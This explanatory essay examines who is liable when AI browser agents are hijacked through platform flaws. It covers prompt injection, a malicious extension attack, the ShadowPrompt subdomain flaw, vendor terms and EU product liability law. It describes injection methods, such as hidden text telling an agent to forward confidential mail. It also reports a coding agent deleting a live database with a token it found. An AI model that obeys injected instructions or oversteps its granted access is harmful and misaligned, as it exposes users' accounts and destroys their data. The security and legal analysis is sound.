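# Who is responsible when an AI agent causes harm through flaws in the software it runs on

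## How agents depend on other software and get hijacked

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that takes actions in other systems for someone, such as clicking, sending, buying or deleting. It reaches those systems through a platform, meaning the browser, the operating system, the add-ons and the online components between the model and the accounts it works on. Several companies usually make these parts, and any part can have a weakness, called a platform flaw. An attacker who finds one may be able to take over the agent. A hijacked agent carries out the attacker's instructions with its user's access to email, files and accounts, which can harm the user or an outsider. Lawyers, companies and security specialists disagree about who should be responsible for that harm: the user, the business that put the agent to work, the company that supplied it, the maker of the browser, the store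 that distributed an add-on, or several of them together.

### One request and the companies behind it

When a user types "file the invoices in my inbox" into Claude in Chrome, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that works inside Google's Chrome browser, the request goes to Claude, a model that runs on remote servers. The model only produces text, so an agent program connects it to the browser. The program sends the model a screenshot of the current page, receives a decision such as "open the second message", passes it to the browser, and repeats this until the job is done. Anthropic supplies both the model and the program. Other agents combine a model and a program from different firms, so "the AI vendor" may mean either firm.

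The agent clicks and types through an extension, an add-on that gives a browser or an agent new abilities. Users install this one from Google's Chrome Web Store, and Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists the permissions they must grant it. Separate permissions let the extension read the text of web pages, open and switch tabs, and download files. The most powerful permission, called "debugger", lets it press buttons, type and take screenshots. Anthropic wrote the extension, but Google distributes it and makes the browser in which it runs. Users can also add skills, plugins and connectors, which extend the agent itself and may come from other developers.

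The browser runs on an operating system, typically Microsoft's Windows or Apple's macOS, which stores a downloaded invoice as a file. The agent also depends on the websites it uses. The inbox might be Gmail, which Google also owns, and the invoices might go into a bookkeeping service whose owner has no dealings with Anthropic. Websites also load hosted components, pieces of code that a supplier maintains for many customers. A common one is the CAPTCHA, the puzzle that tells people from automated visitors. An errand of a minute or two can therefore run on software from half a dozen companies, some of which the user has never heard of.

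The user controls how freely the agent works. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three settings, in which Claude asks for approval as it goes, works while an automated check reviews each action, or works with no check. The browser's side panel starts in the setting with the automated check. A deployer, meaning a business or public body that uses an agent in its own operations, can also restrict the agent to a list of approved sites.

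### Why the user's logins enlarge a flaw

Browsers have long kept websites apart with the same-origin policy, which stops code from one web address from reading data that belongs to another. A flaw in a restaurant's site therefore does not expose its customers' bank accounts. The browser also stores cookies, small files that keep a user logged in to each site. An agent in the browser can get around this separation because it can read a page on one site and then act on another where the user is logged in.

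*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes attacks on several browsers whose agents automatically reused the user's cookies. In one demonstration, the researchers sent a user a malicious Instagram message. When the user asked for a summary of recent messages, the agent collected contact names or snippets of conversation and sent them to the attacker. In another, hostile text from one source led the agent to fetch personal data from an unrelated site where the user was logged in. The firm withheld the products' names because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure, so readers cannot check which ones have since improved.

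In such a case, the attacker steals no password. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, points out that the agent has no credentials of its own and works inside sessions the user has already opened, so there is no unusual login for a security team to notice. Borah works for Akto, a company that sells protection for AI agents, but the point does not depend on Akto's product. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, suggests that designers judge the potential damage by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. By that measure, the size of the original flaw hardly matters, because even a minor bug that lets a stranger give the agent a single instruction could expose everything the agent can reach.

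One remedy is to limit what the agent can access. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a separate browser profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. This works, but an agent without access to the inbox can't file the invoices that arrive there, and Trail of Bits concede that isolating agents this way removes much of the convenience that makes them attractive.

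### Three routes to a hijack

An attacker can plant instructions in something the agent reads, get a malicious extension onto the user's computer, or exploit a platform flaw so that a message from outside reaches the agent as if the user had sent it.

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the agent follows them as though they were legitimate. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* gives an example similar to the invoice errand. A user asks Claude to read recent emails and draft replies to meeting requests. One email, apparently from a supplier, contains white text on a white background, which the user can't see, telling the agent to forward every message containing the word "confidential" to an outside address. An agent that reads invoices from an inbox is vulnerable to the same attack, since anyone can send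 an invoice.

The weakness lies in how language models work. David C compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text that a visitor types into a web form becomes a command to the database behind it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by marking the visitor's text as data, which the database never executes. Language models have no equivalent mark. A model receives the user's request and the supplier's email as one run of text and predicts what should come next. Developers can make a hijack less likely by training the model to favour its user's instructions or by scanning incoming text for suspicious passages, but neither removes the cause. David C calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a helper with real powers that an outsider may always be able to trick into misusing them.

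Vendors largely accept that prompt injection is an ongoing problem. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says it can't be solved once and left behind. Anthropic reports falling attack success rates in its own tests but states that no browser agent is immune. The store listing for its browser extension repeats a warning about hidden instructions.

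It is less clear how often criminals use the method. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* reports on a search by Google's researchers, who looked for known injection patterns in an archive of public web pages. Many of the planted instructions were pranks, or attempts by site owners to have AI assistants praise their company. Some were malicious, and told agents to send credentials to an email address or delete a user's files. Malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though most were crude. The search did not measure how many agents followed the instructions, and it did not cover private email, which would be the invoice agent's main source of risk. Much worse attacks are possible. Borah describes PleaseFix, a set of attacks on five agentic browsers that researchers presented at the Black Hat security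 conference in 2026. With Claude in Chrome, a single request to summarise an inbox was enough to leak the user's Gmail, share the user's Google Drive and hand over several accounts.

A malicious extension lets an attacker act from inside the browser. In September 2026, Forever Security demonstrated one that could reach the AI assistants in five products from different makers: Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft's Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains that all five share a design. Each assistant has one part in the browser, which views the screen and takes actions, and another on the company's servers, which sends the instructions. The browser part follows instructions that come through a particular web page belonging to the vendor. Extensions can alter web pages, as ad blockers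 do, and this one altered the page that delivers the instructions.

The results varied with the powers that each maker had given its assistant. On Chrome the extension could read files and switch on the camera and microphone, but could not direct the agent. On the other four it could. Forever Security presented these as demonstrations, with no known use by criminals, and every one of them required the victim to have the extension running already. Someone must therefore install it, and often a store must list it, which brings in two parties that an attack by email does not involve. (An earlier flaw in Claude in Chrome, ClaudeBleed, allowed even an extension with no declared permissions to command the agent.)

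An attacker doesn't need such an extension if the platform itself relays the attacker's message as the user's own. The model also doesn't have to misjudge anything it reads, because the message arrives through the user's channel and the model follows what appears to be the user's instruction. Training a model to distrust web pages gives little protection here, because nothing about the message shows that it came from one. The clearest example is a pair of flaws that became public in March 2026 under the name ShadowPrompt.

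### The ShadowPrompt case

Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, found that any website could send instructions to Claude's Chrome extension and have Claude treat them as the user's. The user only had to visit the attacker's page, without clicking anything or seeing a permission request. The extension had more than three million users at the time. According to Koi, an attacker could have gained access to a user's Gmail account, read files in Google Drive, exported past conversations with Claude, and sent emails in the user's name.

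Two mistakes, one by Anthropic and one by Arkose Labs, made this possible. Anthropic had built the extension to accept prompts from certain web pages so that it could introduce new users to the product. The extension accepted these prompts from claude.ai and from every subdomain, meaning every address that ends in claude.ai. One subdomain hosted a CAPTCHA supplied by Arkose. The current version of the CAPTCHA was sound, but an old version that was still online had a cross-site scripting flaw, which let outsiders run their own code on the page. Because that code ran at an address ending in claude.ai, the extension accepted its messages as if they came from Anthropic.

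The attack needed both flaws. The extension's broad rule accepted messages from pages that Anthropic and its suppliers controlled, and the scripting flaw let an attacker take control of one of them, an obsolete puzzle page. Without the broad rule, the attacker could not have reached the agent from that page. Cross-site scripting is one of the most familiar flaws on the web, but this instance was serious because it exposed an agent with access to the user's open accounts.

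Koi reported the problem to Anthropic on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. (The Hacker News dates the disclosure to 27 December.) On 15 January 2026 Anthropic released a corrected extension that accepts prompts only from the exact address claude.ai. It closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later, after recognising that people with older versions of the extension would remain exposed until Arkose fixed the flaw in its component. Koi told Arkose about the flaw on 3 February. Arkose confirmed it within a day and fixed it on 19 February.

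The repair took 55 days. Anthropic corrected its own code in 20 days. Arkose took 16 days once Koi contacted it, but that contact came 39 days into the process because the first report went only to Anthropic. For the five weeks between the two fixes, a user's safety depended on whether their computer had received the new version of the extension.

No victim is known. *ShadowPrompt* (2026), a 27 March review by the security company SOCRadar, found that public reporting had confirmed no attack on actual users and identified no attacker. Borah's account, written in September, names no victim either, and its figure of three million users is the number exposed. The lack of known victims is only moderately reassuring, because a victim would have seen nothing on the screen and the stolen data would have left through a session that looked normal. SOCRadar also cautions that a lack of confirmed attacks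 does not prove safety.

Losses that do come to light tend to have more complicated causes. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, by the company's account, attackers stole from the cryptocurrency exchange using a sham interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool. An investigator would have to work out how much the deceived person, the altered software and the AI system each contributed.

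### Three meanings of "responsible"

When an AI agent causes harm through a software flaw, "who is responsible?" can mean who caused the harm, who had a duty to prevent it or fix the flaw, or who must pay. Lawyers call the duty to pay liability. These are often different parties, and much of the argument about AI agents comes from people switching between the three meanings.

Suppose a criminal uses ShadowPrompt against a small business owner in early January 2026. The hijacked agent emails one of the owner's customers new bank details for an unpaid invoice, and the customer sends the money to the criminal.

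The criminal caused the loss. Anthropic's broad rule and Arkose's forgotten component also caused it, in the sense that it would not have happened without them. By the same test, the owner helped cause it by opening the wrong web page, which nobody would call a fault. Causation alone is not much use in deciding who should pay, because it includes too many people.

The duty to prevent or fix the flaws divides differently. Only Anthropic could fix the extension, and only Arkose could fix its component. Anthropic had also chosen to put a supplier's code at an address its extension trusted, so it had some reason to check that code. Arkose could hardly have repaired its flaw before learning of it in February, but it is fair to ask whether it should have left an outdated version online. Google's Chrome browser carried the messages, but it seems to have worked as designed, and no account of the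 case mentions a repair to it. The owner had nothing to repair and, in early January, had no update to install.

Anthropic's safety page tells users that "You remain responsible for all browser actions" Claude performs on their behalf, including messages sent and purchases made. The page does not explain whether "responsible" means that users should supervise the agent or that they should bear the cost of any harm. Supervision would not have helped here, since the attack was invisible. If users bear the cost, the loss falls on the owner, the only party besides the customer who could neither see the flaw nor fix it. The owner might reply that an email written by a criminal was not sent on the owner's behalf. The customer has no agreement with Anthropic or Arkose, and would most likely turn first to the business named on the email for compensation.

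## The case for holding the agent's user or deployer responsible

The customer in that example has good reason to turn to the owner first, because the customer has dealt with the business before and can sue it in a local court. The customer may never have heard of Arkose, and proving what Arkose or Anthropic did wrong would take a technical investigation that could easily cost more than the invoice. A rule that holds the owner responsible for harm the agent causes gives an injured outsider someone to claim from immediately.

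One reason to hold the owner responsible is that the owner chose to use an agent, picked this one, gave it access to the inbox and benefited from the time it saved. Under the legal doctrine of vicarious liability, a business generally has to pay if an employee wrongfully injures someone in the course of work, even if it hired and supervised the employee carefully. The usual justification is that whoever gains from the work should also bear its losses. On this view, a business should not escape that burden by replacing the employee with software.

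The user or deployer also decides how much the agent can reach. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes what happened in late April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent from the company Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem while working in a test environment. It found an access token for PocketOS's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, which held the live database. The backups went too. All this took about nine seconds. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but the agent's surroundings contained a token that could delete live data, and the token mattered more than the rules. No attacker had a hand in this, though one who hijacked the agent would have found the same token. (Brinsa, a consultant, adds that the cloud platform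 never asked for a second confirmation, so a supplier could have prevented the loss as well.)

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (June 2026) calls this party the "Agent Owner" and gives it "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions". The model adds this role to the five in the industry body's earlier framework for AI systems, which divides 247 security controls among parties from the cloud provider to the customer. The owner can leave a control to a supplier but remains accountable if the supplier gets it wrong. Such a rule is useful because agents pass work to other agents, and without it each company in the chain can blame the next.

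An industry model of accountability doesn't make anyone liable to an injured outsider unless a contract or a court adopts it. Even then, an owner whose accountability is "non-delegable" would not necessarily bear the loss alone. Under the non-delegable duties that already exist in law, a person who hires a contractor is liable for some of the contractor's carelessness, but can usually try to recover the money from the contractor afterwards. Whether it is fair to hold deployers responsible depends largely on whether they can do the same with their software suppliers.

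Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he promised to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. If an agent can't be an independent actor, some person or company must answer for what it does, and whoever set it to work is an obvious candidate.

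Ferguson was talking about AI companies, however. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, he was objecting to the use of human-sounding language to shield companies from outcomes they had caused, and the FTC reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR within days. Brinsa cautions that the remarks reflect an enforcement instinct and that no rule or court holding supports them. Ferguson has also been less willing to hold makers liable than the remarks suggest. In 2024 he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, an AI writing service, arguing that the provider of a product with lawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.

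His tool argument fits an agent that does what its user asked, but it fits a hijacked agent less well because a criminal is giving the instructions. Holding the user responsible for a hijacked agent depends on the other arguments, about choice, access and gain.

### What the law has decided so far

The clearest ruling against a deployer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. A chatbot on the airline's website had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline liable. According to a June 2026 review of the law on agents by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the tribunal reasoned that a company is responsible for the information on its website whether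 it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

The Air Canada chatbot case is good authority against a company that blames its software, but weaker authority when an attacker has hijacked the agent. The chatbot made a mistake about Air Canada's own prices without any attacker's involvement, and the passenger did not ask the tribunal to choose between the airline and a supplier.

A federal court in California has applied the same body of law to a vendor. Workday sells AI tools that employers use to screen job applicants. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the court allowed discrimination claims against Workday to proceed on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent, in the older legal sense of a person or company that acts for another, called the principal. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated, but Frankfurt Kurnit considers the ruling significant because it suggests that a vendor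 can be directly liable along with, or instead of, the company that uses its product.

They expect courts to borrow from this law of agency when an AI agent causes harm, and to ask whether the person or company that deployed it had authorised what it did. Authority could come from an instruction, a permission setting or a habit of letting the agent handle certain tasks. It could also come from the principal's conduct, if that leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act. A principal who knowingly keeps the benefit of an unauthorised act may also have to accept its consequences.

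In the invoice fraud, the owner never authorised the email and gained nothing from it. The customer would have to argue that the email appeared to be authorised, because it came from the owner's real account, which normally sends the invoices. The owner would answer that a stranger created that appearance. Both arguments are reasonable, and there is hardly any precedent for choosing between them.

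In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided the first major US appeal about a browser agent, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), and lifted an order that had barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's site. The court held that, on the facts before it, the user "accesses" Amazon's computers with the agent's help, so Perplexity had probably not broken the federal anti-hacking law. It expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions in other contexts, including claims for compensation.

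MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused to reconsider in September, so the ruling stands. Perplexity had argued that its agent is "mere computer software" with no intent apart from the user's directions, which relies on the user directing the agent. Vendors may be tempted to read the ruling more broadly and make the same argument when a victim asks for money, but the argument doesn't fit a hijack, in which someone else directs the agent.

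The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), usually called AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. This applies to deployers, but also to the AI vendor, a company that adapts the vendor's model and, since there is no exemption for individuals, an ordinary user. The law does not obviously cover a company that merely lists an extension in a store or supplies a CAPTCHA, so such a company could presumably still argue that the agent was to blame.

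A defendant without this defence can still win the case. The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which AB 316 created, lets a defendant argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. The injured person must still prove a claim under ordinary law. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis prepared for legislators, gives the example of a company that skips safety tests on its navigation software. A pedestrian hurt in the resulting crash must show that the company owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. The company can reply that the carmaker should have fitted a manual override.

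The technology industry group TechNet complained that the bill would create strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, by removing arguments about foreseeability and user error. That objection is hard to support because the final text still allows those arguments. The analysis calls the bill "largely preemptive" because nobody had yet tested the "AI did it" defence in court.

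AB 316 changes even less in hijacking cases than TechNet feared. A deployer whose agent was hijacked through ShadowPrompt would argue that a criminal took control through flaws in other companies' software. The law still allows such arguments about causation and other people's fault. The deployer would have no reason to claim that the agent acted on its own.

### What users agree to

Vendors' contracts are more definite about who is responsible. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users of its personal agents, called dots, responsible for "actions [the agents] take and content they share on your behalf". Users must give clear instructions, set suitable limits and review what the agents do and write. They are also responsible for purchases the agents make for them, and must monitor their accounts and raise any errors with the bank or payment provider.

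This clause is more explicit about supervision than Anthropic's warning that users remain responsible for browser actions. Like that warning, it makes no separate provision for an agent under a stranger's control. A court might well read it as covering only the agent's ordinary mistakes.

OpenAI's terms are harsher for users who link ChatGPT to outside applications. OpenAI warns that it has not developed or verified third-party apps and that users connect them at their own risk. It advises users to enable an app only if they know and trust it and have read the app's terms. An ordinary user can follow all of this advice and still not learn about a flaw in the app's code.

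OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, limit what a user can recover from the company. OpenAI supplies the service "as is" and does not promise that content will be secure. It excludes liability for lost profits, lost data and other indirect losses. It caps its total liability for everything else at $100 or the amount the user paid for the service over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater, so someone on a $20 monthly plan can recover at most $240.

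In the same section, OpenAI names its suppliers, licensors and distributors as intended beneficiaries of these limits. If a supplier's component had a flaw like the one in Arkose's CAPTCHA, the supplier could try to invoke those limits against a user it had never dealt with. Users also agree to bring disputes individually, in arbitration, unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account. They can still use a small claims court, but they give up class actions, the usual way to sue when a flaw costs many people a little money each.

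A business that uses OpenAI's services under these terms also agrees to indemnify OpenAI, which means covering its costs, including lawyers' fees, from outsiders' claims connected with the business's use. Individual consumers make no such promise. The service terms also describe an indemnity from OpenAI to customers who build on its models or buy its enterprise products, but it covers claims that the AI's output infringes someone's intellectual property, not losses such as a customer's payment of a forged invoice.

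Suppose the small business owner had been using an OpenAI agent under the terms for individuals, and the customer lost $8,000. If the customer sues the owner and wins, the owner can recover at most $240 from OpenAI, which would probably argue that the loss is indirect and that it therefore owes nothing. The customer could instead sue OpenAI directly, since the customer never agreed to the cap. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that contracts between a business and its vendor generally don't bind consumers or regulators. But if OpenAI lost, it could ask the owner to reimburse it under the indemnity. Either way, the owner bears nearly all of the $8,000 loss under the contract.

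The OpenAI terms weaken the case for deployer responsibility more than any ruling so far. Letting the customer collect from the owner is reasonable if the owner can then recover the money from whoever left the flaw open. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, a newspaper guide to the law on agents that break into other companies' systems, reports an expert's comparison with a shop that sells a faulty product, pays the customer and then pursues the manufacturer. The OpenAI terms would block most of the owner's recovery.

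### When the law overrides the contract

Consumer law can make some of these clauses unenforceable. In the EU and the UK, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage. A clause that made consumers pay for a vendor's own security failure and capped their claims at a few months' fees would be clearly open to challenge under this rule. American courts can refuse to enforce a term they find unconscionable, which roughly means that it is grossly one-sided and the weaker party had no real chance to negotiate it. That test is usually harder to meet than the EU and UK one. OpenAI's liability cap applies only as far as local law permits.

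A consumer who gets a liability cap struck out must still show that the vendor broke the contract or some other legal duty. The rules also protect only people acting outside their trade or business. The owner in the example was collecting payment for work, so they probably wouldn't apply, even though the owner had no more power than a consumer to change OpenAI's terms. British law tests some standard terms between businesses for reasonableness, but courts are more willing to hold a business than a consumer to the deal it signed.

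### What deployers should do, and what they must take on trust

Holding deployers responsible is easier to defend if they know what careful use looks like, and governments have begun to describe it. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools and data, decide when a person must approve its actions, test it before and after launch, and train its users. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, asks organisations to plan for failures in third-party software and data. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tells designers to judge an agent by the worst an attacker could do with its tools.

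Some of these precautions work even when the platform is faulty. An agent that has never had access to payroll data cannot leak it, even if an attacker takes control of the agent. A payment limit set at the bank still applies when an attacker fully controls the browser. PocketOS could have kept its database by storing the token and the backups elsewhere. A deployer that ignores measures like these has a poor excuse for the extra damage a hijack does as a result.

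Other precautions depend on the platform being sound. Human approval helps only if the software accurately shows the person the proposed action and waits for an answer, and ShadowPrompt's victims would have seen no request. Reviewing an agent's communications, as OpenAI requires, is little use if the first sign of trouble is an email the agent has already sent.

Logs have the same weakness. Ferguson strongly emphasises audit trails, and Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need records of who authorised each task, which permissions they gave and what limits applied. But in the ShadowPrompt case, a log kept by the extension might well have recorded the theft as the user's request, and an investigator who trusted it would have blamed the victim.

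A deployer can reduce this risk somewhat by checking its suppliers. It can ask how quickly a vendor repairs flaws and how the vendor isolates agents from web pages. But it could hardly have discovered that an old CAPTCHA was still online at one of Anthropic's addresses, when Anthropic itself seems not to have noticed. Under guidance that tells deployers to manage third-party risk, they have a duty to ask questions and prepare for failure, but the guidance doesn't enable them to inspect and repair somebody else's software.

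### An exchange and a consumer

The case for holding the deployer responsible is strong in the Binance theft of October 2026, in which attackers reportedly used a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool. Binance's customers would expect it to answer for the theft however the attackers got in. Because the AI tool was its own, Binance could decide what the tool could reach and what approval it needed. Binance also had far more money for security than a car rental software company or a person using an agent to manage email.

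The case is easy partly because Binance was the deployer and also supplied its own internal tool, so nobody has to choose between deployer and supplier. Responsibility for the tampered developer tool is harder to assign. If another company's carelessness let attackers alter it, Binance would have a reasonable claim against that company, but Binance's customers should not have to wait for the outcome. If the internal tool ran on someone else's model or framework, a flaw there would raise the same question. Binance's account, as reported, does not show how the loss should be divided between these causes.

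Suppose ShadowPrompt exposed a consumer's private files. The consumer had installed a popular extension from an official store and granted the permissions it needed to work. The attack gave them no warning and no chance to refuse. But they chose the agent and benefited from its help, so two of the arguments for responsibility still apply. They could also have followed Anthropic's advice and kept the agent away from sensitive accounts, though that would have made it less useful.

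Here the only person harmed is the user. A business that pays its customer has gained from the agent and is compensating someone who did not, but when a consumer "takes responsibility" for their own stolen data, nobody is compensated and the two companies that made the mistakes keep their money. The argument that whoever gains from the agent should be responsible also applies to Anthropic, which profits from each user who lets Claude into a browser.

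There is a good case for holding deployers responsible when they are businesses, because a business can negotiate its contract, insure itself and restrict what the agent can access. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that companies can ask vendors to indemnify them for an agent's unauthorised conduct, breaches of privacy law and malfunctions, while vendors will try to limit damages and require human oversight in return. A bank that signs a large contract has a real chance of getting some of these protections. If it accepts a low cap on the vendor's liability in exchange for a lower price, a court has little reason to undo the deal, provided that outsiders harmed by the agent can still recover damages from the bank.

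The reply is weaker for smaller deployers. PocketOS may have been able to compare vendors, but a small company can rarely change a leading AI vendor's terms, and an owner who clicks "accept" on a $20 subscription never does. These businesses can still limit an agent's access, which supports making them pay for losses they could have contained, such as the deletion of backups the agent could reach.

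Consumers can do little more than choose which accounts to open to the agent. They can't negotiate, few will have insurance that covers a hijacked agent, and OpenAI's remedy for anyone who dislikes a change in its terms is to stop using the service. The argument that injured people can find the user more easily is also limited. The experts in the Independent Tribune's guide thought the most obvious target for a lawsuit over a break-in was the company that created the agent, with the deployer as another possible target. A consumer who has lost files can already identify the vendor from the name on the extension, but still needs a legal ground for making it pay.

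## The case for holding makers liable without proof of fault

Product liability law may give that consumer a claim. Under this form of strict liability, the maker of a faulty product must pay for certain kinds of harm, however careful it was. Someone burned by a faulty kettle must show that the kettle was unsafe and caused the burn, but doesn't have to find out who made a mistake at the factory. From 9 December 2026, European Union law extends this rule to software, including AI agents.

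### Why makers should pay even when they were careful

The simplest argument for strict liability is that vendors should pay for the harm their AI agents cause because they earn money from every subscription. Some subscribers will suffer a hijack that reasonable care would not have prevented, and supporters regard those losses as a cost of selling the product, like running servers. If users bear the losses, the agent's price is too low to reflect the harm it does, and the vendor has too little reason to make it safer.

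Makers also know their products best. Anthropic could read its extension's code, ask Arkose which versions of the CAPTCHA were still online, and change the design if the answer was worrying. Under a rule based on carelessness, a court asks whether a sensible company would have taken the precautions that the victim's lawyers have thought of. A company that has to pay whether or not it was careless has a reason to look for precautions that no outsider would think of.

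A maker can spread a loss among its customers, but a customer who loses $8,000 to a forged invoice has to bear it alone. If hijacks had cost the Claude extension's three million users $3 million in total, Anthropic could have covered the loss by charging each user about a dollar more.

Victims can't see inside the product, but to prove carelessness they would need to know who reviewed the code, what that person knew and what the company decided not to fix. Lawmakers relied on this point in the recitals (explanatory paragraphs) of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the final draft of the new product liability law. The recitals describe liability without fault as the "sole means" of sharing the risks of modern technology fairly.

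These arguments are better at showing that makers should pay than at showing which maker should, because an agent asked to file invoices may depend on half a dozen makers, whereas a product like a kettle usually has one obvious maker. The arguments also work differently for prompt injection, a weakness that vendors know about but can't remove. Strict liability can't make them fix it, but it can make them pay for releasing a vulnerable agent with access to a user's whole inbox. A vendor might then reduce the access or raise the price, and supporters of strict liability would accept either.

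### The dispute in the European Parliament

In a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for a new AI liability law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that AI companies should answer for harm as other manufacturers do: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called it a "big mistake" to withdraw the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission had proposed in 2022 and dropped in 2025.

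That directive dealt with claims under national law in which the victim has to prove fault, and it would have made two parts of the proof easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim showed that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused what the AI did. Reviving the directive would therefore help victims, but it would not make AI companies strictly liable, as the charger maker is.

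Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and needs less regulation. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, has also said repeatedly that the Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. The Act sets safety duties and lets regulators fine companies that break them. If it prevents harm, fewer people will need compensation. But it does not itself give an injured person a claim for damages, so it is a poor answer to who pays when prevention fails.

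Members on both the left and the right see gaps in the law. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that they include the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss, van Sparrentak and the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, as Stanciuc notes. He did so after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

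Van Sparrentak also wants the new law to cover testing and development, where the existing rules leave a gap. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a maker is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the EU market nor put it into service there. A laboratory whose unreleased model broke into someone's computer during a test could probably use that defence.

### When and where the new rules apply

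The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) points out that people disputed whether software was a product under the old law. The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. In May 2026, the EU corrected this date from 9 December, which would have left a one-day gap between the two laws.

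Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so a person hijacked through ShadowPrompt in early 2026 could not use the new ones. However, the law firm Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules. Under Article 4(18), product safety law determines what counts as substantial. Where that law sets no threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee, and create a new hazard or raise the risk. An update that let a browser agent make payments for the first time might qualify, but a routine bug fix would not.

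The directive takes effect through national law, which each member state had to update by 9 December. In August, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had prepared drafts and seven had taken first steps. The firm found no progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany has since finished, passing a law on 8 October and publishing it on 27 October. Austria had only a ministry draft on 4 December, when Januschewsky checked the parliament's website.

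Delay matters because a person generally can't sue a private company under a directive that their country has not yet written into its law. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a victim may have a claim against the state for the delay, but neither is as useful as a direct claim against the maker. So for the first months, a victim's rights may depend on whether they live in Germany or Austria.

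### Who made what in ShadowPrompt

Suppose Anthropic had first released its extension in January 2027, with the same two flaws, in a country that had adopted the new rules. Software is a product under Article 4(1), including, according to the recitals, software that runs in the cloud, so the definition covers both the extension on the user's computer and the Claude model on a remote server. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product or sells it under their own name, and the recitals expressly include providers of AI systems. Anthropic does both, so it is the agent's manufacturer.

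When two companies supply an agent, both may be makers. Cursor's coding agent, which deleted the PocketOS database, ran on Anthropic's model. Cursor would be the maker of the agent and Anthropic the maker of a component, which Article 4(4) defines broadly enough to include a digital service that the product needs to work. If a defect in the model made the agent defective, an injured person could claim from either company.

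Arkose's liability is harder to settle. Under Article 8(1)(b), the maker of a defective component is liable if the product's maker allowed the two to be connected and the component made the product defective. Anthropic built the extension to accept messages from the CAPTCHA's address, so a claimant could argue that the CAPTCHA was a connected component of the extension. Arkose would reply that it supplied a puzzle for a website and had nothing to do with the extension.

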